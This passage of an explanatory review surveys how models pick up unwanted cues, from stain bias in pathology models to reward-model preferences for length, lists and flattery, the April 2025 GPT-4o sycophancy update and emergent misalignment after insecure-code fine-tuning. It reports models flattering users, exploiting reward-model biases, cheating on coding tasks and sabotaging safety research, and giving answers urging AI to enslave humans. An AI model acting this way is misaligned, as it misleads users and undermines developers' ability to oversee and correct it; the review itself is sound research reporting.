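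Researchers now build the remedy into the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses a public dataset in which the same tissue appears in 13 stains, each scanned by seven machines. The method trains small add-ons to a model so that pictures of the same spot get similar features whatever the stain or scanner. The study applied it to seven models and measured a robustness index, which is the share of neighbouring patches that match in tissue class, among those that match in either tissue class or hospital but not both.

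The index rose for every model, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to a range of 0.84–0.91. The researchers also used the index to decide when to stop training, which slightly inflates the result. Average tissue-classification accuracy on that benchmark hardly changed, but the AUC on a separate set of 38 classification tasks improved for all seven models.

Most of the models ended close to 0.9, regardless of where they started. The training varied only stain and scanner, so differences in how hospitals take and cut their samples could explain some of the remaining errors. Tissue types that look alike could also explain some of them.

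## Reward models: length, formatting and flattery

Developers train chatbots to write answers that score well with a second model, the *reward model*, so a chatbot learns to produce any cue that the reward model wrongly favours. A tumour detector can also rely on the wrong cue, such as a laboratory's dyes, but the laboratory does not change its dyes in response.

### How a cue gets into a chatbot

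A reward model reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same question, after a person (or sometimes another model) has picked the better answer in each pair. The usual method converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,y_1) - r(q,y_2)\big)$$

Here q is the question, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. A two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The data record which answer people picked, but not why. If people often pick the longer answer because it contains more information, the reward model can fit their choices partly by giving points for length.

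The developers then have a language model write answers to many prompts. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original language model, and the ideal result is then

$$\pi(y \mid q) \propto \pi_0(y \mid q)\, e^{r(q,y)/\beta}$$

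where π₀ is the probability of an answer before this training, π is its probability afterwards, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model gives an extra half point to any answer with a bulleted list, and lists make answers neither better nor worse. That is a mild preference. Between two otherwise equal answers, it gives the one with the list a 62% chance of winning. But training multiplies the odds of a list by e^(0.5/β). With β = 0.1, a language model that used lists in 20% of its answers would end up using them in 97%.

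*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same process for flattery. People favour agreeable answers when they compare them, the reward model learns this preference, and training then makes the language model more agreeable. Training also causes a distribution shift, because the reward model learned from answers that earlier models wrote, and the new language model moves away from those answers towards whatever the reward model overrates.

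### How the list grew

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for five unwanted cues: length, list formatting, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), jargon and vagueness. The first three were not predictions, because earlier studies cited in the paper had already observed them in trained models. By 2023 researchers had reported that reward models favoured long answers and that chatbots tended to agree with users' opinions. Reports of a preference for lists followed in 2024.

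Jargon and vagueness came a little closer to being predicted. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite no earlier evidence that reward models favour either. Before testing for this, they suggested reasons why training might encourage both (a vague claim is harder to prove wrong). But they had already noticed jargon and vagueness in chatbots' writing when they suggested those reasons.

Other researchers choose their cues in much the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five style cues, including length and the number of paragraphs, because earlier work or its own experiments had shown models using them. The list of cues for reward models has therefore come mostly from biases already observed in models. The researchers behind the HANS test, by contrast, worked out their three heuristics from the training data and the design of the models.

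### Pairs that differ in one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured each cue separately, using 100 questions per cue. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote an answer and then rewrote it to exaggerate the cue. In the jargon version, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". A second rewrite then removed the cue. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

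Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, 40.6% for flattery and 12.6% for formatting. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

The 39.4% is not a pure measure of bias, because two judges who picked answers at random would disagree half the time without either favouring anything. The reward models, for example, chose the flattering version somewhat less often than people did, so most of the 40.6% must reflect disagreement about which particular answers were better. The gap between how often the models and the people chose the exaggerated version measures bias more directly. It averaged 20.5 percentage points across the five features, and was large for jargon and vagueness, the two newest entries on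 the list.

The researchers also asked three commercial chatbots to pick the better answer, as developers often do to save money on human judges. The chatbots chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

To find the source of the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. People had chosen the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. A model could easily learn to favour lists from the first imbalance. The imbalance for jargon is slight, yet the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did. They suggest that reward models turn weak patterns in the data into strong preferences. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on data with only the imbalance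 removed.

### Correcting and overcorrecting

As a remedy, they added training pairs in which the worse answer has the cue. They took pairs where neither answer had the cue and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it. After retraining on these examples, the average gap between models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and the rate of disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

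Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Length improved by only 3.4 points. Disagreement over formatting rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and over flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so training against these cues pushed the models too far the other way. A developer needs to know how strongly a model relies on a cue, as well as the cue's name. (For flattery, agreement with people may also be the wrong target, since people can enjoy flattery that does them no good.)

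Something similar has happened with length, the oldest entry. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a public leaderboard, on school maths questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer averaging 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance with answers of ordinary length, but chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose makers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Length still affected their scores, but a developer who checked only for a preference for long answers would have missed it.

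The models also still relied on other familiar cues. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five models preferred a wrong answer without this hedge to the same answer with it. Fein and colleagues tested for flattery by adding a wrong suggestion from the user, only to questions that a reward model got right without one. The models then favored the user's suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

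The study added two cues to the list: the position of an answer among several options and the writing style of particular language models. Writing style explained on average only about 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranked answers, but 4% to 16% for some individual language models.

### Remedies that need a name

Retraining is not always necessary. Fein and colleagues take a reward model's internal features for answers with the cue and for answers without it, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly represents the cue. They then remove that direction from the features h of every new answer:

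$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The remedy reduced the effects of length, hedging and, in three of the models, position. In one test, each reward model had to pick the best of 64 answers to a maths question. The remedy cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length therefore did affect the scores, but it accounted for few of the wrong picks.

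The method failed for flattery. Whenever it made the reward models side less often with users who were wrong, it also made them side less often with users who were right or caused some other loss. Agreement with the user and agreement with the truth seem to share a direction in the features, much as background and object did in CLIP's features for the city and country cars.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) target formatting more precisely. They wrote 500 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had formatting marks. Using a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits a model's internal activity into many features, they found the ten features that responded most reliably to the formatting and switched them off. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on test questions where style favors the worse answer. As in Waterbirds, though, the test was built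 around the cue that the remedy removes.

### Can a remedy do without a name?

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a method can in principle separate the cues a reward model should rely on from those it should not, without being told which are which, if the preferences come from several people who differ enough. One rater may be swayed by length and another by politeness, while both care whether the answer is correct. A method that keeps only what all the raters' choices have in common would keep correctness and discard the rest.

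The proof assumes that every rater considers every aspect of quality and that no unwanted cue sways all of them. If all the raters like lists at least a little, the method cannot separate lists from quality. This is a serious restriction, because widely shared tastes are the most likely to show up in the pooled data. Ng and colleagues then describe and test a practical method for the easier case, in which somebody has named the cue.

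### Searching for cues without a list

Another approach is to have a program look for the cues and leave the remedy for later. A good reason to search the reward model directly is that when Anthropic recreated a language model trained to exploit reward-model biases, simple methods that looked only at the language model's inputs and outputs failed to uncover this objective.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, gave a language model sets of answers with their reward model scores and asked what the high-scoring answers had in common. Other language models then rewrote answers to add or remove each suggested feature. A feature counted as a bias if adding it raised the reward model's score while a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the answer to be worse. The program kept the most promising features, generated variations on them and tested those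 in the same way.

The search covered one leading reward model and 20 topics. It produced 17 candidates across seven of the topics, and ten of those candidates passed a final test on new prompts. One candidate was a preference for three spaces between words, which probably nobody would have listed in advance. The search found it by accident. A sampled answer contained a typing error, so the program tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the score, then repeated words, which lowered it more, and then extra spaces, which raised it.

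A chatbot may never learn to use triple spaces, because it would have to write them occasionally before training could reinforce the habit. More worryingly, the reward model gave higher scores to answers about made-up events when they included a quotation from a supposed official. In a broader follow-up test, Wang and colleagues found that plausible invented details in general raised the score substantially, while the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time. The method replaces the list with a judge's opinion of what is undesirable, so it cannot find a cue that the judge also prefers.

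In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each explanation by adding the supposed cue to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, and trained the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests. They then ran it on 50 pairs of answers and kept only explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. Another language model grouped these explanations into six mechanisms.

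The researchers describe the search as free of predefined categories, but the instructions used to create the explainer's first training examples already named several possible shortcuts, including length, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation. The training data also included the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues had written. The six mechanisms are therefore less new than they appear:

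| Mechanism | What it adds to an answer | Already named? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | The same content in more words | Yes, as length |
| Polished prestige style | More formal or technical wording | Yes, as prestige language and jargon |
| Assertive decisiveness | Firmer wording, such as "should" for "can" | Yes, as confidence |
| Contextual mirroring | The user's own details or feelings, restated | Partly, as validation and flattery |
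| Scope broadening | Related topics that nobody asked about | Not as such, though it adds length |
| Quantified uncertainty | Precise ranges or confidence percentages | Not as such |

Quantified uncertainty is the strongest candidate for a new cue, although researchers had already tested how reward models respond to confidence ratings attached to answers. Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise "I'm not entirely sure", but a made-up "80–90% confidence" can apparently raise a score. The two findings come from studies of different reward models, so the contrast may not hold within a single model. Still, anyone listing the older cue, "expressions of uncertainty", would have to specify which kind and whether it raises or lowers the score.

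Retraining each reward model against the mechanisms found for it helped somewhat. On a test of resistance to such tricks, the model in the table improved from 70.2% to 78.7%. But retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so targeting the mechanisms accounted for only 2.5 of the 8.5 points. For two other reward models, targeting added 3.1 and 0.4 points. On a second test, it added 4.4 points for the model in the table, and 5.3 and 0.3 for the others.

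### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The cues described so far were found in reward models under test. In April 2025, one that had been on the list for years, flattery, affected a product with a huge number of users. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

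OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the button data favoured agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no figures for the effect of each change, so the buttons probably contributed, but this is unproven.

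The update had gone through four kinds of check before release:

- *Automated evaluations* of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- *Safety evaluations* concentrated on harm that malicious users might do, and on high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- *Trials with a small number of users* suggested that people liked the new version.
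- *Hands-on testing* by experienced staff produced some reports that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though the testers were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results elsewhere and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trials could hardly have shown whether the unease was justified, because they measured approval, partly through the same buttons that had supplied the new reward signal, and people tend to approve of flattery. Any test set that comes from the same source as the training data has this weakness. Comparing the reward signal with people's choices would have had it too.

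OpenAI knew about the cue before the release. It had published rules against sycophancy in its models, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But the release process did not include a test for sycophancy, and a test would have helped only if its results could block a release. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

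### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of using the word "goblin" to a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mostly in odd metaphors. At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". It used the word nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

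The researchers compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage a nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. OpenAI had applied this signal only when training the Nerdy personality, but the creature words spread to answers given without that personality. One likely reason is that developers reuse a model's answers to train later models. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

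Probably no one could have listed goblins in advance. Users and employees noticed the word because it is rare and funny, and a reward for a more ordinary phrase might have gone unnoticed for longer. Once the researchers knew the word, they could find the faulty signal, remove it and filter the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

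## Experiments on whether people can spot the cue

Experiments have tested three different abilities: naming a cue before seeing the model, finding it in a trained model with the help of tools, and judging it once somebody has pointed it out. Someone can be good at one and bad at another, and the experiments give very different results for each. ChatGPT's goblins are an example of the third, since it was easy to agree that the habit was unwanted once users had noticed it.

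### Naming a cue before seeing the model

To measure how often advance guesses are right, researchers would have to take a representative set of models that people are about to use, ask the developers to list unwanted cues, and check later which cues caused errors. No published study appears to have done this, so there is no general success rate to quote. (Researchers have tried to predict the results of particular fine-tuning experiments, but those are not a sample of deployed models either.)

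*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a proper test, with a language model making the guesses. The study looked for features that sway chatbots in three simulated decisions: whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or admit a student. For each task, a language model read 30 applications and proposed features that might affect the decision. It had not seen any of the decisions, so it was guessing in advance. It then rewrote applications in pairs, one with the feature and one without, and the researchers counted how often a chatbot accepted one copy and rejected the other.

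The language model made 647 proposals. Automatic checks removed about half of them because they were duplicates or because the rewriting had also changed something else. The researchers wanted hidden influences, so they also dropped any feature that a chatbot often gave as a reason for its decision. This left 372 combinations of a feature and a chatbot for the six chatbots with full published counts. The feature had a statistically significant effect in 49 of these combinations (13%).

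Some of the dropped features clearly mattered, so that figure is not the share of all proposals that affected decisions. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, but the chatbot openly mentioned it in 79% of its responses. The 49 also include several versions of the same idea, such as changing an applicant's first name and changing the pronouns.

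Of the 49 effects, 43 involved gender, race, ethnicity or religion, which most people would have listed in advance. All 43 favoured women or minorities, so a developer who had listed "bias against women" would have named the right feature but expected the wrong direction. The other six involved Spanish ability, English proficiency and formal writing, which earlier manual audits had not covered. These effects did not carry over reliably between tasks. For example, formal writing affected loan decisions but had no significant effect on hiring.

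As Arcuschin and colleagues point out, the method tests only features that the language model proposes. Asking a second language model may not help much. *SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4 to propose misleading cues for models that take both pictures and text, and found that other language models proposed many of the same ones. The researchers took this overlap as a sign that their results did not depend on the choice of language model. The overlap also suggests that several language models would miss the same cues.

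The share of proposed patterns that a model actually uses also depends heavily on the task. In *UNMASK*, BERT used nearly all of the language-inference and abusive-comment patterns that survived the statistical tests, but none of the 13 film-review patterns that the search could check. The film-review patterns were words such as "superb" and "terrible", which are strongly linked to the answer because they express the opinion the model is supposed to detect. When a language model reworded the reviews to remove these words but keep the opinion, BERT's predictions hardly changed.

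### Predicting which of two cues a classifier will use

Sometimes people can name two cues that always go together in the training data but don't know which one a model will learn. If all the code in a dataset has Spanish text and all the prose is in English, a classifier could learn to tell code from prose or Spanish from English. In a recent experiment with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, classifiers trained on data like this mostly sorted by language when tested on Spanish prose and English code.

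The experiment covered 37 features of text and 663 pairs of them, and gave each feature a number called its *feature strength*. The strengths satisfy, approximately,

$$d(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of features A and B, and d(A,B) is the average log-odds that the classifier gave to A's answer on passages where the two features point to different answers. The difference between the strengths predicts d(A,B), much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts the result of a game. In an invented example, if language has a strength of 5 and code has a strength of 2, the expected log-odds are 3, or a probability of about 95% for the answer that fits the language.

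To test the predictions, the researchers calculated the strengths from all the pairs except one and used them to predict the winner of the remaining pair. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs when the researchers fine-tuned the whole language model, and for 96.5% when they trained only a probe on its internal features. This is much more accurate than any result for open-ended guessing, but the task is much easier because someone has to name both features first and measure each against others. The strengths for the two training methods were also only weakly correlated, so measurements made with one are a poor guide to the other.

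Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features. If the lies in a training set also differ from the honest passages in tone or format, a classifier meant to detect lies may well learn the tone or format instead. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned classifier rely more on it, but had little effect on a probe. AI tools wrote much of the experiment's code. The lead researcher thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but gave the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

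### Finding a cue with tools

In a well-known experiment on explanations, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" when there was snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

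Twelve of the 27 students mentioned the snow or the background, among other guesses, when asked how the classifier told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a tool that marks the parts of a picture that most affected the prediction. After that, 25 mentioned the snow, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

The two mistakes gave the students a strong hint, so even their first answers were not advance guesses. More than half still missed the snow. The improvement probably came mostly from the explanations, but no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without them. Snow is also an easy cue for a tool like LIME, because it fills a part of the picture that LIME can mark and everybody recognises it.

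Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested harder cases. They planted one of three cues in the training pictures: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In a task where the network estimated bone age from hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on every X-ray of a child before puberty. The other tasks used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as relying on the cue only if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of the predictions to the linked answer. For networks trained without the cue, the figure had to be below 10%.

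They tried three kinds of explanation:

- *Feature attribution* highlights the pixels that most affected a prediction.
- *Concept activation* measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has chosen and illustrated with examples.
- *Training-point ranking* lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew what to look for, feature attribution and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes but were less able to detect the blur. When the researchers didn't know, none of the methods reliably exposed the problem. A heat map can highlight a tag only if the user examines a picture that has one, and someone has to think of tags as a possible concept before concept activation can test for them.

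The feature attribution measurements are slightly more encouraging than this conclusion. The researchers compared heat maps of ordinary hand X-rays from a network that relied on the tag with those from a clean one. For three of the four attribution methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, where 1 means identical, so the shortcut changed the maps. But a developer with a single network has no clean copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, but its evaluation also compares networks with and without the shortcut.

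Feature attribution also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag in networks that ignored it. For the dog pictures, Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heat map resembled one that marked only the tag. The scores were 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for clean ones, so a user could hardly have told the two kinds of network apart.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted cue.

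| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Predictions and highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions and influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions and concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but the median participant rejected the classifier only after receiving a warning and seeing concept scores. Concept scores can reveal a cue only if someone has already named it. Seeing the influential training pictures also lowered unwarned participants' rating of a clean classifier from 4 to 3, so some of the caution was not specific to the bad classifier.

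### Guessing from groups of mistakes

Another type of tool sorts a model's mistakes into groups of similar pictures, so that people can work out what each group has in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested two such tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, on a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning or computer vision each saw 12 groups of 20 pictures. For each group, they described the kind of picture on which the network does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". For comparison, some of the groups were random mistakes.

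The researchers then looked for more pictures that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% were correct.

| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions | Pictures that fitted the description, out of 20 |
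|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, but PlaneSpot's advantage over random mistakes was not statistically significant. The students had also seen the network's mistakes, so people guessing before the network is trained would probably do worse.

A description that fitted nearly every picture in a group was no more likely to be right than other descriptions, although it looks more convincing. For the groups from the two tools, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the tools look for mistakes. A tool might collect a dozen giraffes behind fences that the network missed and leave out a hundred that it found. Someone looking at the group would conclude that fences confuse the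 network, and might pay to collect more pictures of fences.

Three students described each group, and they often disagreed. For the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three gave the same description only 25% of the time, and each gave a different one 30% of the time. A developer who asks two colleagues to interpret such a group may therefore get two different answers.

Software can test guesses about a model's cues before anybody acts on them. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that guesses which visual attributes a model relies on, checks the guess on new pictures and revises it if the model doesn't behave as expected. It did better than agents that stopped at their first guess. However, the benchmark used to test it covers 18 kinds of reliance based on weaknesses that researchers had already described, so a good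 score is weak evidence that the agent would find a new kind.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for associations in models that match pictures with text, without needing a specific task or labelled examples. One model, given a collection of face photographs and the word "person", was more likely to retrieve pictures of Asian men and women and of people smiling. The researchers checked 15 associations from several models on a second collection, and 14 went in the same direction. Those 14 are unlikely to be quirks of the first collection, but somebody still has to decide whether they matter.

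### Judging a cue once somebody has pointed it out

People do much better when a tool has found the cue and they only have to say whether a model should use it. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this with a classifier trained to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right for 94.0% of test posts but only 57.3% of websites on the same subjects, because it relied on details such as authors' names. Crowd workers with no background in machine learning saw the words that had most affected its predictions and marked the ones to delete.

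After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, the classifier was more accurate on the websites, even though the workers did not know about this test. Each version took them about 11 minutes in total. They also agreed fairly well on which words to delete. Of the roughly 200 words deleted on average, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers.

Judging image features takes more preparation, because a network's internal features don't come with names. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) selected the five features that contributed most to each of 232 ImageNet categories, or 1,160 in total. For each feature, five crowd workers saw the pictures that activated it most strongly, with the relevant areas highlighted, and decided whether the feature showed the object itself, a separate object or the background. For 160 features, most workers chose a separate object or the background,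 and the researchers classed these features as spurious.

For the category "drake" (a male duck), a standard network was right 95.4% of the time. Adding light noise to the area of any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while the same noise on parts of the duck lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In this category, the workers identified cues that the network depended on.

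The study's 95% agreement rate comes from a second test. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers in that test thought the highlighting marked the same thing in pictures that activated the feature strongly and in pictures that activated it less. This shows that the features were consistent enough to recognise, but it does not measure how often workers agreed that a feature was unwanted.

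*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) covered all 1,000 ImageNet categories, with ten features for each. One machine-learning researcher looked through the features in about 13 hours and marked 337 as spurious. A second person checked only those 337 and agreed on 322 (96%), spread over 233 categories. The agreement rate therefore doesn't account for any spurious features the first person missed.

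They then looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. Several standard networks classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. The networks even labelled some pictures of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a category for bees.

*Salient ImageNet* did not find the bird feeder, so its crowd workers never saw it and could not reject it. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the features that *Salient ImageNet* selected for hummingbirds all responded to similar pictures, whereas their own method separated the training pictures into more varied groups.

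Someone who knows hummingbirds might have named the feeder as a cue without any tool, since feeders are clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures. Neither study asked people to guess before looking at the features. A new experiment could easily do this by giving people only the category names and comparing their guesses with the 322 confirmed features.

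## Fine-tuned language models: behaviour nobody had listed

Someone who looks through enough training pictures can find a bird feeder in them. In 2025, researchers described a failure in language models that nobody could have found by reading the training examples, because none of them contained the behaviour. The failure came from *fine-tuning*, further training of a finished language model on a small set of examples, usually to teach it a skill or a way of answering.

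### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each one, a user who appears to be a beginner asks for some simple Python code, and the answer contains a security flaw that it doesn't mention. According to Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. That was the purpose of the training. But the fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, about 20% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, praised the Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. (*Misalignment* is a tendency to act against what developers and users want.)

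Evans reports in *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 talk, that training on secure code for the same requests produced no misalignment. Training on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a computer security class, produced almost none. The misalignment therefore depended on training the model to give insecure code to users who had not asked for it and would probably not notice the flaws.

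The team also compared a jailbroken model, one fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions, whereas the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes. A developer who checked the insecure-code model only for weakened refusals would have missed most of its misalignment.

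The effect varies a good deal between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) confirmed it in GPT-4o, where the largest increase was 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception. But only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs, and those two were very large. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why it is bad to hide a flaw from a beginner.

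Other training data have the same effect, sometimes in weaker models too. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to questions on other subjects 27% to 35% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found broad misalignment after training on bad advice in many fields, but not after training on good advice in the same fields. In a more realistic experiment by Anthropic, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. According to Evans, that model became broadly misaligned and tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic used it on a real codebase.

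In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also produced some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. Someone screening training data for danger would remove bad medical advice and might catch insecure code, but would have no reason to remove answers like these.

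### Why a narrow flaw can spread

Evans explains the effect by asking what sort of assistant would write such code. A helpful assistant would hardly ever hide a flaw from a beginner, but a malicious one might do it often. Each example is therefore evidence of malice, and training moves the model slightly in that direction. The argument resembles Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(h)\prod_i P(\text{example}_i \mid h)$$

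Here h is a kind of assistant, P(h) is how plausible that kind is before fine-tuning, and the product multiplies the probabilities that it would write each example.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a helpful assistant hides a flaw 1% of the time, while a broadly malicious assistant and one that is malicious only about code both do so 80% of the time. At the start, the broadly malicious assistant is 1,000 times less plausible than the helpful one. The narrowly malicious one is 100,000 times less plausible, because such assistants hardly ever appear in the text that language models learn from. Each example of a hidden flaw multiplies the odds of either malicious assistant over the helpful one by 80. After three examples, the broadly malicious assistant is 512 times more plausible than the helpful one. It is still 100 times more plausible than the narrow one, because the examples fit both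 equally well.

If the user asks for flawed code, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the odds don't change. This fits the comparison with the security class. Now suppose the developers mix in ordinary friendly conversations, and that a broadly malicious assistant is half as likely as a narrowly malicious one to write each of them. Ten such conversations then make the narrow assistant about 10 times as likely as the broad one, and the model behaves well except when it writes code.

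A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation, and researchers still disagree about why models generalise so broadly from narrow data. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that general misalignment fits the training data with a lower loss than the narrow kind and is more robust to disturbances. They had to add a penalty to the training to get a model to learn the narrow kind.

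### Could anyone have predicted it?

Evans says he knows of no theory that predicted the result. His team also asked people in a small survey to predict the outcome, without revealing that it was surprising, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans gave no figures, so the survey can't show how rare a correct guess would be. In his 2025 talk, he listed predicting such behaviour in advance as an open problem.

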